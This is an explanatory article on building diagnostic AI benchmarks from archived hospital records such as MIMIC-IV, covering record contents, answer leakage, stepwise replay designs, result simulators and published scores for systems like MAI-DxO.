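# Archived medical records as tests of AI diagnosis: reconstructing clinical reasoning and the limits of retrospective cases

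## How a hospital visit becomes a test case

An archived case is a test case for diagnostic AI built from the electronic health record (EHR) of a patient whose care is over. The EHR is the hospital's digital file on the patient and contains notes, orders, results, diagnoses and billing codes. Researchers select the information a doctor might have had at the time, give it to an AI system and ask for a diagnosis. They then compare the answer with a reference standard, the diagnosis or judgement they treat as correct, which usually comes from the same file. A set of such cases with a fixed scoring rule is a benchmark, which researchers use to compare systems.

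Many of the systems researchers now test are large language models (LLMs), AI models that read and write text. Some receive the whole case at once, while others work as LLM agents, which act in steps. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which the agent reads a short account of the patient, orders examinations, gets the results and commits to a diagnosis. Either way, the test depends on a file that hospital staff wrote for other purposes.

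### The parts of the record

Many people write an EHR, at different times and for different readers. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires a hospital's record to include practitioners' orders, nursing notes, medication records, vital signs, laboratory and radiology reports, a discharge summary and a final diagnosis.

The triage note comes first in an emergency visit. A nurse usually writes it within minutes of the patient's arrival to decide how urgently they need a doctor. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) lists its contents at one Boston hospital: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, a pain score, an urgency grade from 1 (most severe) to 5, and the chief complaint, a few words giving the patient's reason for coming.

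The emergency physician then takes a history, examines the patient and writes a note for whoever takes over. If the patient stays, the ward team writes a longer admission note. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a history and physical examination to be in the file within 24 hours of admission and before any operation that needs anaesthesia. These early notes are the best written source for what the doctors thought before they knew the diagnosis. Together with the triage note, they supply most of the presentation-time information, which is what staff knew and wrote down when the patient arrived, before the work-up.

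Doctors also place orders, through a system that records the time of each request. The time is useful to researchers, but the entry contains little else. It may show that someone asked for an X-ray at 22:40 but not what they suspected. Laboratory results come back as numbers, and the radiologist's findings as a written report. A typical chest X-ray report has four headings: the reason for the scan, earlier scans for comparison, the findings, and an "impression", which is the radiologist's conclusion and often names the disease.

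The hospital writes a discharge summary at the end of a patient's stay, when the doctors usually know the diagnosis, for the people who will look after the patient next. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Discharge Summary and Care Coordination* (2014), it is often the only document that passes between the hospital and the next place of care, and the hospital may have up to 30 days after discharge to finish it. A family doctor needs to know what the patient had, what the hospital did about it and which tablets to continue, but not which diagnoses the team considered and dropped on the first night. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, warn that such summaries may omit distracting observations, competing hypotheses and the uncertainty at the time, and may also contain text copied from an earlier stay.

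Billing codes are added last, after the patient has left. Trained coders read the signed notes and translate them into the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard catalogue of numbered diagnoses, so that the hospital can charge for the stay. In the Boston records, Schwethelm and colleagues counted about 12 codes per admission, against about three diagnoses in the doctors' own discharge lists. When they matched the two lists by wording, they could link fewer than half of the doctors' diagnoses to a code's title. Many of the mismatches they inspected looked like differences of phrasing rather than obvious errors, but a researcher who needs a reference standard still has to choose between the two lists.

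### MIMIC-IV

Many of these tests draw on MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version 3 covers 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). Every patient was seen in the emergency department or an intensive care unit, and 141,175 were seen only in the emergency department. Anyone may apply for access after taking a course in research ethics and signing an agreement not to share the data or try to identify patients.

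The privacy terms have affected which models researchers could test. In 2024 one group could not send cases to commercial models such as GPT-4 under these terms, so it tested only models it could run itself. By 2026 Schwethelm and colleagues were processing the notes with Google's Gemini, under an agreement that Google would store nothing.

To hide identities, the database's makers moved each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. All of one patient's dates move together, so a four-hour gap between two blood tests is still a four-hour gap. This makes it possible to replay a case by releasing the recorded findings piece by piece in the order they arrived. However, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) point out in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that staff typically receive interim results of bacterial cultures, while the database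 has only the final reading. A doctor may therefore have acted on a result before the date recorded for it.

A linked module holds triage notes and other data from about 425,000 emergency visits between 2011 and 2019, but even there, major events such as placing a breathing tube can be hard to find. Another module holds free-text notes. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) count 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports in *MIMIC-IV-Note*. The MIMIC documentation lists no other kind of note, and Zhu and colleagues stress that there is no emergency physician's note from the time of the visit.

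That gap is a problem for anyone testing diagnosis, who has only a few words from the triage desk and a polished narrative from the day of discharge. Schwethelm and colleagues compared the chief complaints in the 137,035 admissions that have one from both sources. After standardizing capitalization and punctuation, they found the same wording in 11.0% of them. A looser comparison raised the share to 29.2%. Much of the difference is harmless, since triage staff use abbreviations and the later entries add context, but one can't replace the other.

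### An invented patient

The patient in this table is invented. She is 29 and healthy, and she comes to an emergency department on a Monday evening with abdominal pain.

| Time | Event | What the staff learn | What they think it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 21:10 | Triage | "Abd pain, vomiting". Temperature 37.9 °C, heart rate 104, pain 7 out of 10, urgency 3 | Almost any abdominal illness |
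| 22:00 | History and examination | The pain began around the navel that morning and has moved to the lower right, where she is tender. She ate shellfish on Sunday and her flatmate is vomiting too. Her period is a week late | Food poisoning, ectopic pregnancy, an ovarian cyst, appendicitis |
| 23:20 | Blood and urine tests | White blood cells raised. Pregnancy test negative. A trace of blood in the urine | Ectopic pregnancy now very unlikely; a kidney stone joins the list |
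| Tuesday 01:05 | CT scan | A swollen appendix with inflamed tissue around it, no stone | Appendicitis, almost certainly |
| 07:30 | Operation | The surgeon removes an inflamed appendix with a small hole in it | Appendicitis with perforation |
| Thursday 14:00 | Discharge summary | Nothing new | Appendicitis with perforation |

On Thursday a junior doctor writes the summary. Its history section describes a healthy woman of 29 with one day of pain that moved from the navel to the lower right abdomen, along with vomiting and a low fever. All of this is true, and the patient reported it on Monday night, but the summary leaves out the shellfish, the flatmate, the late period and the blood in the urine. What remains is a textbook description of appendicitis. The summary is good for the family doctor's purposes, but it turns a case with four or five plausible diagnoses into one with an obvious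 answer.

If this woman were in MIMIC-IV, a researcher would find her triage entry, her blood results, the radiologist's report, the Thursday summary and the billing codes. The physician's note from 22:00, the only full account of what she said that night, would be missing. The triage entry is a poor substitute because it records less than the physician knew an hour later.

Zhu and colleagues make a similar point with their own invented patient, a 68-year-old woman whose triage entry lists only "weakness" as the complaint. Her later summary mentions black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen, which together suggest bleeding in the gut. A reader with only the text cannot tell whether a physician learned both facts at the bedside or someone picked them out afterwards because the diagnosis was known.

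### Four steps from patient to score

Turning this woman's hospital visit into a number in a results table takes four steps, and information can be lost or inadvertently added at each one.

1. At the visit, staff lose whatever they never ask about or test for.
2. In the record, the writers leave out doubts and dead ends, and add conclusions that they reached later.
3. In the rewritten case, researchers or an LLM cut the file down to size, and may drop a finding that mattered, insert a false one or let the answer slip through (leakage).
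4. In the scored answer, a whole line of reasoning shrinks to a match or a mismatch with the reference standard, which may itself be wrong.

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, describe in detail how they turned hospital records into test cases. They looked in MIMIC-IV for patients with one of four causes of abdominal pain: appendicitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder, the pancreas or small pouches in the bowel wall. They made a first list from billing codes, then checked the discharge diagnoses by hand and kept only patients with one of the four diseases listed first. They took the history and physical examination from the discharge summary. They excluded patients whose history already named the disease, most of whom had come from elsewhere already diagnosed, and patients with no recorded physical examination,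 laboratory tests or abdominal scan.

The researchers kept only the first value of each laboratory test, to show the patient's condition before treatment. They kept only the findings from each radiology report, because a radiologist's stated diagnosis would have made the task trivial. They replaced any remaining mentions of the disease's name with three underscores. The resulting dataset had 2,400 cases.

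The invented woman's case would have passed every filter. A model would receive Monday's history as recorded on Thursday, her first white cell count but not the later ones, and a description of a swollen appendix with the word "appendicitis" blanked out.

Other teams use an LLM for the rewriting, which introduces different errors. Schwethelm and colleagues used LLMs and simple text rules to turn 300,720 discharge summaries into tables, and three doctors checked samples of the LLM's output against the notes. Accuracy was above 92% in every section they checked. Among 13,744 judgements, the doctors recorded 231 omissions and 14 fabrications. In one fabrication, the note listed two stents, the small tubes that hold a vessel open, without giving a location. The model entered them as coronary stents, which gave the patient a heart condition that the note did not mention. These error rates are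 good for a research table, but a single invented heart condition could lead to a wrong diagnosis in a test case.

Scoring also involves choices. Hager and colleagues accepted any medically correct name for the disease, but Meditron, a medical LLM that newer models have long since overtaken, still did badly on inflamed gallbladders because it mostly answered "gallstones". Gallstones are a common cause of the inflammation, so the answer was close, but it counted as wrong. Zhu and colleagues had their models choose from 50 broad groups of diagnoses, which simplifies scoring but hides distinctions within each group.

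### Why researchers use archived cases

Despite these problems, old records are appealing partly because the patients are real. Their files have gaps and irrelevant results, and some patients don't fit the textbook. Exam questions and written vignettes tend to supply every relevant fact and offer a list of answers. LLMs were passing medical licensing exams well before Hager and colleagues found them failing on hospital cases.

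Archived cases are also plentiful, and they have become cheap to prepare. Hager and colleagues covered four diseases. Two years later, Schwethelm and colleagues assembled 10,000 cases across 19 diseases. A clinician chose diseases that the available tests could settle, and automatic filters then selected the admissions. Extracting information from all 300,720 discharge summaries cost 1,894.61 euros in model fees, or less than a cent per summary. By comparison, the datasets of discharge summaries that people had marked up by hand contained a few hundred notes each.

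Safety is a stronger reason than cost to test on archived cases. If an agent skips a scan or misses a perforated appendix, it harms nobody, because the patient's visit ended long ago. Researchers can therefore test models that no hospital would use on patients, which includes most models early in development.

Finally, researchers can run an archived case any number of times and change the order of the information, which they couldn't do with a patient in the emergency department. Hager and colleagues gave the same 80 cases to four hospital doctors and five models, with 20 runs per model. On their wider set of cases, they changed the order of the examination, blood results and scans, and this often changed the diagnosis.

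These advantages have made old records the default in some fields. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, a survey of tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, cites a systematic review of LLMs applied to health records in paediatric and surgical care. The studies in that review relied almost entirely on retrospective text, and hardly any evaluated a model during real clinical work.

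## Replaying a record as a sequence of decisions

A hospital record is complete by the time a researcher opens it, but the doctors who wrote it had to decide one step at a time what to find out next. A replay restores some of that difficulty by releasing the findings gradually, either in time order or on request. An agent that requests findings has to choose its own tests and judge when it has enough evidence, which are skills that a complete case summary can't assess.

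### One case, step by step

Researchers first extract the findings from the file and record the date and time of each, where the file gives them. They choose what the agent may see at the start, usually the complaint and its history, and hide the later findings. A simulator, a program that plays the patient or supplies test results, holds the hidden findings. At each step, the agent either requests more information or commits to a diagnosis. After each request, the simulator returns a result, which the agent adds to what it already had. The case ends when the agent commits to a diagnosis, which the researchers score against the reference standard.

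The invented woman with appendicitis might go through a replay like this:

| Step | The agent's action | The simulator's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Woman of 29, one day of abdominal pain that moved from the navel to the lower right, vomiting |
| 1 | Requests a physical examination | Tender in the lower right abdomen, temperature 37.9 °C |
| 2 | Requests a white cell count and a pregnancy test | White cells raised, pregnancy test negative |
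| 3 | Requests an ultrasound scan | The file has no ultrasound |
| 4 | Requests a CT scan | Swollen appendix with inflamed tissue around it, no stone |
| 5 | Diagnoses appendicitis | Case over; the answer matches the reference standard |

Some notation makes it easier to compare designs. Let h₀ be the opening information. At step t the agent reads hₜ₋₁, which is everything it has so far, and chooses an action aₜ. The simulator returns a result rₜ, and the information grows:

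hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + (aₜ, rₜ)

In the table, a₁ is the request for an examination, r₁ is the tenderness and temperature, and h₁ is the opening history plus a₁ and r₁. Benchmarks differ mainly in who chooses a and where r comes from.

A replay on request usually doesn't simulate the passage of time. The woman had her CT scan at 01:05, three hours after the doctor examined her, but the agent gets the report in the next message, so her appendix can't perforate before the report arrives. Hager and colleagues, who kept only the first value of each blood test, considered returning later values whenever a model repeated a request. They decided against it because results taken days apart might conflict and the models then available reasoned poorly about time.

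### Fixed disclosure and replay on request

In the simplest kind of replay, fixed stepwise disclosure, the agent does not choose any actions. Researchers set the order of the findings in advance, and the model outputs suspected diagnoses after each instalment. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind built from US medical licensing exam questions rather than hospital records. It divides each question into sections that imitate a hospital file, such as present illness, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging. For every step after the opening complaint, the dataset lists the diagnoses a reader should suspect at that point and the reasons for them. Physicians wrote these lists for 680 questions, and an LLM drafted those for the other 558, which medical reviewers then corrected. The 1,238 questions yielded 3,078 steps, of which 305 form the test set.

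This design gives a score for every step, whereas a replay on request often gives only one, for the final diagnosis. The score here is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses an expected diagnosis or lists an unexpected one. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early 2025 model and the best of those tested, scored 0.66 when it had only what the patient reported and 0.76 from the third step onwards. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.47 and 0.57 at the same points.

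These scores overstate the models' ability, because at each step the models also received the correct list of suspicions from the step before. When Choi and colleagues gave o3-mini its own earlier answers instead, its overall score fell from 0.72 to 0.10. It made 275 wrong diagnoses and recovered from none of them. The researchers attribute the drop to errors that carry over from one step to the next, but some other difference between the two tests must account for part of it, because the score also fell by 0.52 at the first scored step, where the model has no earlier diagnosis to carry over.

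Fixed disclosure also reveals someone else's decisions. Choi and colleagues point out that the later findings in an exam question reflect the earlier ones, because doctors choose tests according to what they already suspect. A pelvic ultrasound report, for example, is evidence that someone thought the scan was worth doing. In the notation above, the researchers have filled in every a, and the model supplies only the diagnosis. Replay on request leaves those choices to the agent, but the simulator then needs a reply to anything the agent might request.

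### From four diseases to nineteen

Before 2024, this kind of testing was small in scale. Hager and colleagues knew of only one study that had followed an LLM through a whole diagnostic work-up, and it used hypothetical cases of 36 patients and provided lists of possible answers. Their own dataset, MIMIC-CDM, has 2,400 hospital cases, and the model has to name the disease without a list.

The model began with the history of the present illness. It could request a physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging, and had to name the specific test or scan, for example "abdominal ultrasound". The program stopped the model as soon as it started to write an observation, because the model might otherwise have made up the result. The program then looked up the result. For blood tests, it used a dictionary to match synonyms and expand panel names, so a request for a "complete blood count" returned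 all the values in it. For scans, it matched the type of scan and the part of the body, and returned the earliest report, then the next one if the model requested the same scan again. Any request for a physical examination returned the whole examination.

Three models, all built on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, could follow these instructions. They diagnosed 45.5%, 53.9% and 54.9% of the cases correctly. When the same models received all the relevant findings at the start, they scored 58.8%, 65.1% and 67.8%, so having to gather the evidence lowered their accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points. Part of this drop came from what the models failed to request. OASST correctly diagnosed 44.1% of the patients with pancreatitis and asked for pancreatic enzymes in only 56.5% of them, although the guidelines call for that test. WizardLM asked for a physical examination in fewer than two thirds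 of all cases. The models also often made a diagnosis without requesting an abdominal scan.

These scores are now of historical interest. The models could read only about 2,400 words at a time, so the program sometimes made them summarize their findings partway through a case. But several of the same researchers used the procedure again in late 2026, for the 19 diseases of MIMIC-Note-Extract. In this version, the agent can review the patient's history, examine the patient, or order laboratory tests, imaging or other studies such as an electrocardiogram (ECG).

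The newer benchmark also requires more specific requests. In MIMIC-CDM, any request for an examination returned findings for the heart, lungs and abdomen together, including signs the model had not specifically requested. In the newer benchmark, a model receives abdominal findings only if it requests an abdominal examination. Schwethelm and colleagues report that the larger models they tested diagnosed 82% to 88% of cases correctly, compared with 51.3% for Qwen3.5 2B, a very small model. Reasoning at length before answering improved the performance of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but worsened that of Qwen3.6.

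Much of the rise from about 50% to more than 80% over two years probably reflects better models, but the cases also changed. The newer benchmark's filters could require a case to include the decisive evidence, such as an ECG for a patient with a heart attack. An agent working on such cases is less likely to request a test that is missing from the record, but the benchmark then covers only patients whose doctors had ordered the expected tests.

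### Putting narrative text in order

Blood tests and scans are easy to put in order because MIMIC-IV stores a time with each one. The history and physical examination are harder to place because they come from the discharge summary. The database's makers removed explicit dates and times from it to protect patients, but left relative expressions such as "since yesterday" or "three years ago".

When Schwethelm and colleagues converted the summaries into tables, they kept a column in the examination table that separates findings on admission from those at discharge. Researchers can therefore drop findings from the last day, when the doctors already knew the diagnosis. On the original four-disease cases, every model they tested did at least as well with this version of the data as with the older extracts, so the models had apparently not been relying on those late findings.

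When the text gives no usable time for an event, researchers place it by convention. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put the physical examination first in every patient's sequence and ordered the other tests by their recorded times. Putting the examination first is usually a fair guess, although a nurse may well draw blood before the doctor arrives.

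Longer passages are even harder to handle. Schwethelm and colleagues found no reliable way to split the history of the present illness and the account of the hospital stay into fields, so they left both as continuous text. They suggest that later work could turn such passages into chains of events. An earlier project had used an LLM to break about 267,000 discharge summaries into short items such as "fever".

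Even a perfect timeline of events would not show what staff knew at each point, because they often learn of things long after they happen. The invented woman's pain moved on Monday morning, her doctor heard about it at 22:00, and a junior doctor wrote the surviving account on Thursday. If she had first mentioned an old bowel operation on Tuesday, the summary would probably list it in her history, and the replay would give it to the agent at the start. To prevent this, researchers would need to know when staff learned each fact, but narrative text mostly records when events happened.

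### When the agent asks for a test that nobody did

The central difficulty of replay on request, seen at step 3 in the table, is that an EHR contains results only for the tests that someone ordered, and an agent may request a different one. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes pilot tests at Microsoft AI on published case reports. A significant share of the requests, from physicians as well as models, were for details that the reports didn't contain.

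Both MIMIC benchmarks run on real records despite these gaps, but only by refusing some requests. Qiu and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the gaps rule out real records for fully interactive tests because missing results would keep interrupting the work-up. The alternatives to refusing a request are to have an LLM invent a result that fits the case, or to train a model on many patients' records to predict one.

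### Reporting the test as unavailable

In MIMIC-CDM, the program tells the model that the information it requested is unavailable and asks for another action. Schwethelm and colleagues present the refusal as a practical problem: "The lab cannot perform the troponin test for this patient". (Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.) The main advantage of this approach is that every result the model sees came from the patient's own file.

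Hager and colleagues defend it on two grounds. The first is that the database holds everything the hospital recorded during the stay, and since the hospital reached a diagnosis, the file should contain enough information to make one. This holds for an agent that investigates in roughly the same way as the doctors did. But the invented woman's late period would be a good reason to examine her ovaries with ultrasound, and an agent that planned its work-up around that scan would have to abandon the plan. It might then score worse than an agent that guessed which tests her doctors had ordered.

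They also argue that real hospitals have broken scanners and missing tests, and that a useful system should cope with them. That is true, but a scanner breaks down regardless of what is wrong with the patient. In an archived case, a test is usually missing because the doctors saw no need for it, so telling the agent that it is unavailable gives away a clue. MIMIC-CDM contains 227 reports of a specialized scan of the bile and pancreatic ducts. If an agent requests that scan and gets a report, it learns before reading the findings that the doctors suspected a problem in the ducts. It could also request one test after another just to see which ones were done.

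Nori and colleagues first used the reply "Not Available" but dropped it because it showed which requests departed from the path of the original case and discouraged other reasonable ways of reaching the diagnosis.

### Inventing a result that fits

When the agent requests a finding that is missing from the record, SDBench invents one instead of refusing the request. The benchmark uses 304 cases of real patients with difficult illnesses, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published as diagnostic exercises between 2017 and 2025. The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or give its only diagnosis.

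An LLM called the Gatekeeper answers the requests. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and is given the full case report and the final diagnosis. Physicians wrote its rules. It refuses vague requests, so an agent has to order a "CBC" rather than "blood work". It gives findings without interpreting them, and it withholds any finding that would prove the diagnosis unless the agent orders the exact test. If the case report has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper makes up one consistent with the rest of the case, and the agent cannot tell that it is invented.

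Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, some real and some invented, for anything improper. They flagged eight, but after discussion decided that none had leaked the diagnosis. This is reassuring about leaks, but less so about accuracy. The physicians could judge whether an invented result was plausible, but not whether it was correct, because the patient never had the test.

The method assumes that an LLM can work out what a test would have shown. Often this is easy, as with a routine chest X-ray in someone whose lungs are fine. But the invented results may be too tidy. Asked for an ultrasound of the invented woman, an LLM with "appendicitis" in its input may well describe a swollen appendix, though real ultrasounds often don't show the appendix at all. An agent pursuing the wrong diagnosis may get a clearly normal result that leads it to reconsider, where a real patient might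 have had a false alarm or a harmless cyst that wasted a day. Tests would then separate diseases better in the simulation than in a hospital. A simulator that holds the diagnosis can also reveal it, which is a form of leakage that researchers can measure.

### Predicting a result from other patients' records

Qiu and colleagues built DiagGym, a model trained specifically to produce test results. They trained a small general-purpose LLM with 7 billion parameters on the records of 114,239 MIMIC-IV patients with 4,897 different diseases, and it learned to generate each patient's recorded results one at a time. In the notation used above, DiagGym draws rₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the action aₜ (the name of the next test), the earlier actions and results, and a patient profile. The profile contains the patient's background and final diagnosis. The diagnosis is hidden from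 the agent but influences every result the agent receives.

The researchers tested DiagGym on 863 further patients, each with a different disease. GPT-4o rated 96.9% of DiagGym's sequences of results as coherent, against 88.8% for DeepSeek-v3, a much larger general model not trained for the task. Three physicians reviewed a sample of 100 cases, and a majority of them found 95% of DiagGym's sequences coherent, against 54% of DeepSeek-v3's. For similarity to the patient's real results, DiagGym received an average of 3.6 out of 5 from GPT-4o and 4.5 from the physicians. DiagGym's numerical results varied slightly less from patient to patient than the real ones did.

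DiagGym is therefore good at producing believable results. However, Qiu and colleagues could compare its output only with the results of tests that patients had actually had, while DiagGym is meant to predict the results of tests they hadn't. Doctors tend to order pancreatic enzyme tests for patients they suspect have pancreatitis, so most of the enzyme results DiagGym was trained on come from such patients. It is unknown how well it predicts enzyme levels for patients whose doctors saw no reason to check them. The profile also includes the diagnosis, so if the hospital got the diagnosis wrong, the predicted results will tend to support the mistake. The same is true of the results that SDBench's Gatekeeper invents.

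Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that DiagGym is a statistical model of text and does not simulate how diseases work. They also warn that it may be biased because its training patients came from emergency and intensive care. DiagGym is fast enough to train an agent by trial and error. It generates a result in about half a second on one graphics processor, whereas DeepSeek-v3 needed 16. The researchers used DiagGym to train DiagAgent, which they rewarded for correct diagnoses, relevant tests and short work-ups.

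DiagBench, the test set used for DiagAgent, contains 2,257 cases that physicians had checked. Of these, 750 came from MIMIC-IV and the rest from published case reports, sample transcripts of outpatient records and a collection of synthetic patients. For 399 cases, senior physicians also wrote a total of 3,318 weighted criteria for judging the work-up, such as whether the agent ruled out an important alternative.

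DiagBench has two modes. In the first, the model sees the real results up to a certain point and must name either the next test or the diagnosis. In the second, it starts with the opening information and gets all its results from DiagGym. The best version of DiagAgent diagnosed 87.9% of the MIMIC-IV cases correctly when it had the results the doctors had collected, but only 62.6% when it had to choose tests and rely on DiagGym. Hager and colleagues had seen a similar though smaller drop with Llama 2.

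In the DiagGym mode, DiagAgent beat its nearest competitor by 11.2 percentage points on the MIMIC-IV cases. On cases from outside MIMIC-IV, it led Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, by only 3.7 points. DiagAgent had trained inside DiagGym and its competitors had not, so some of the lead may come from familiarity with the simulator. Familiarity can't explain all of it, because DiagAgent also did better on the outside cases when the results did not come from DiagGym, diagnosing 92.6% correctly, against 87.1% for GPT-4o.

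### Microsoft's results on published cases

The best-known scores from this kind of replay come from MAI-DxO, a system that Microsoft tested on SDBench. One LLM plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second chooses up to three tests per round. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. A second LLM scores the final answer from 1 to 5. A score of at least 4 counts as correct, meaning that the patient's care would stay largely the same.

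The cases are published teaching cases, not raw hospital records. The journal chose them because they were difficult and instructive, and their authors already knew the diagnosis when they wrote them up. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a system finds disease where there is none, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge.

In the 2025 preprint, MAI-DxO ran on OpenAI's o3, a model from the same year. Its standard version diagnosed 81.9% of the 304 cases correctly, at an estimated $4,735 per case for tests and visits. A version that combined several panels reached 85.5% at $7,184 per case. Most of this accuracy came from o3, which scored 78.6% with a simple prompt. The panel's clearer benefit was lower cost, since tests and visits came to $7,850 per case with o3 alone.

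One case shows how the panel saved money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 pursued an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons a patient might find in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer and confirmed the answer with a targeted test, at a total cost of $795.

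The preprint also reports that 21 physicians from the US and UK, working through the same Gatekeeper, averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. They had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. They worked without colleagues and could not use search engines, LLMs or any other online medical source. Nori and colleagues banned these sources mainly because the answers are online, but the ban also took away resources that doctors normally use. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, but this doesn't seem to have favoured the AI systems in the comparison, which tended to do slightly better on those 56 than on the full set.

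*Science* published a later version of the study on October 22, 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports accuracy of about 83% for MAI-DxO on the 304 cases and about 36% for physicians who were allowed to look things up.

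The physicians scored much higher than in the preprint, and MAI-DxO is now a little over twice as accurate as they are, down from roughly four times. Access to reference material is an obvious explanation, although the two versions of the study may differ in other ways. The newer comparison is fairer because doctors do look things up, but the physicians are still generalists working on cases that many of them would refer to a specialist.

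DoNews also describes a case from the *Science* paper. The patient had months of falls, weak legs and easy bruising, along with bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. Microsoft next plans to work with a US medical centre and have real patients use the system directly.

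## Whether notes show how the clinician reasoned

A replay shows which tests an agent requests and which diagnosis it reaches. Some researchers also want to judge its reasoning by comparing it with sound reasoning about the same patient, and the treating doctor seems the obvious source. However, the hospital file contains only what people wrote, which can differ a lot from what the doctor thought.

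A doctor's thoughts, their actions and the text of the record can each occur without the others. The thoughts are the diagnoses they consider, how likely they find each one, and why. The actions are the questions they ask, the examinations they perform and the tests they order. The text is whatever the file contains afterwards. A doctor may think of a disease and do nothing about it, press on an abdomen and forget to write it down, or click a button that enters "lungs clear" without having listened to the patient's chest.

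### Two doctors, one set of orders

Suppose a researcher sees that the invented woman with appendicitis had a pregnancy test and then a CT scan. The researcher concludes that her doctor first suspected an ectopic pregnancy and later switched to appendicitis. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The doctor chose each test to answer a question about the diagnosis.
2. Only one line of thought fits the tests.
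3. The events described in the notes took place.
4. The notes include everything that affected the decision.
5. Any reasons given in the notes are the ones the doctor had at the time.

The orders alone can't establish the first two, because two doctors who thought quite differently could have left the same entries:

| Entry in the file | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| 22:10, blood count, urine test and pregnancy test | Her period is late, and a ruptured ectopic pregnancy could kill her, so A wants to rule that out first | The moving pain suggests appendicitis. These tests are the department's standard set, and radiology wants a pregnancy test before any CT scan |
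| 23:25, CT scan | The negative test changes A's mind, and appendicitis is now the leading suspicion | B has wanted this scan since 22:00 and was waiting for the pregnancy result |
| No ultrasound | A no longer sees a reason to look at the ovaries | B would have liked one, but the hospital doesn't offer it at night |

Only Doctor A changed their mind, so an AI agent that moved from ectopic pregnancy to appendicitis would match Doctor A's reasoning but not Doctor B's. The orders don't show which doctor the woman had. They narrow the possibilities a little, since a doctor who had settled on food poisoning would probably not have requested the scan.

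Doctor B's practical reasons are realistic. *Design of a study on suboptimal cognitive acts in the diagnostic process* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2009) mentions patients who refuse a test and hospital rules against requesting certain tests at night. A note from 22:00 listing suspected diagnoses would help distinguish Doctor A from Doctor B, if it was accurate.

### How closely notes match visits

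The most direct way to check a note is to record the visit. For *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) sent actors posing as patients, with hidden recorders, to 36 physicians. They compared 105 notes with the recordings and found 636 errors, with at least one in 90% of the notes. Of these errors, 455 were findings the note left out and 181 were findings that had no basis in the visit. Twenty-one notes justified a higher charge than the recording did, and four justified a lower one.

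False entries seem to be most common for the examinations least relevant to the patient's complaint. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency doctors in training through 180 visits. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time, and three others withdrew their data when they learned its real purpose. Excluding entries too vague to check, the observers could confirm only 53.2% of the body systems that the notes listed as examined. But among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, they confirmed 52 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 6 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat.

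The invented woman's tender abdomen is therefore probably a real finding, but the normal throat in the same note may come from a template. Templated normal findings make the doctor's reasoning harder to reconstruct, because normal findings are the usual evidence that the doctor considered an alternative diagnosis and ruled it out.

Omissions are harder to spot. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues compared the notes from 49 visits to US veterans' clinics with films of those visits. Only 15 notes fully covered the medical issues the patient had raised. When the clinician brought up a psychological or social problem, 92% of the notes covered it, compared with 45% when the patient brought it up. The clinicians may have reasoned that the missing issues were unimportant, or they may have forgotten them.

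The differential diagnosis, the list of diseases a doctor is considering, may also be missing from the notes. *Medico-legal issues related to emergency physicians’ documentation in Canadian emergency departments* covers a sample of 79 legal cases in which expert reviewers criticized absent or thin documentation 117 times. Of these criticisms, 69 concerned the stage of care that includes the history, the examination and the differential diagnosis. Cases that lead to legal action are not typical, but a researcher could not tell Doctor A from Doctor B if the differential were missing.

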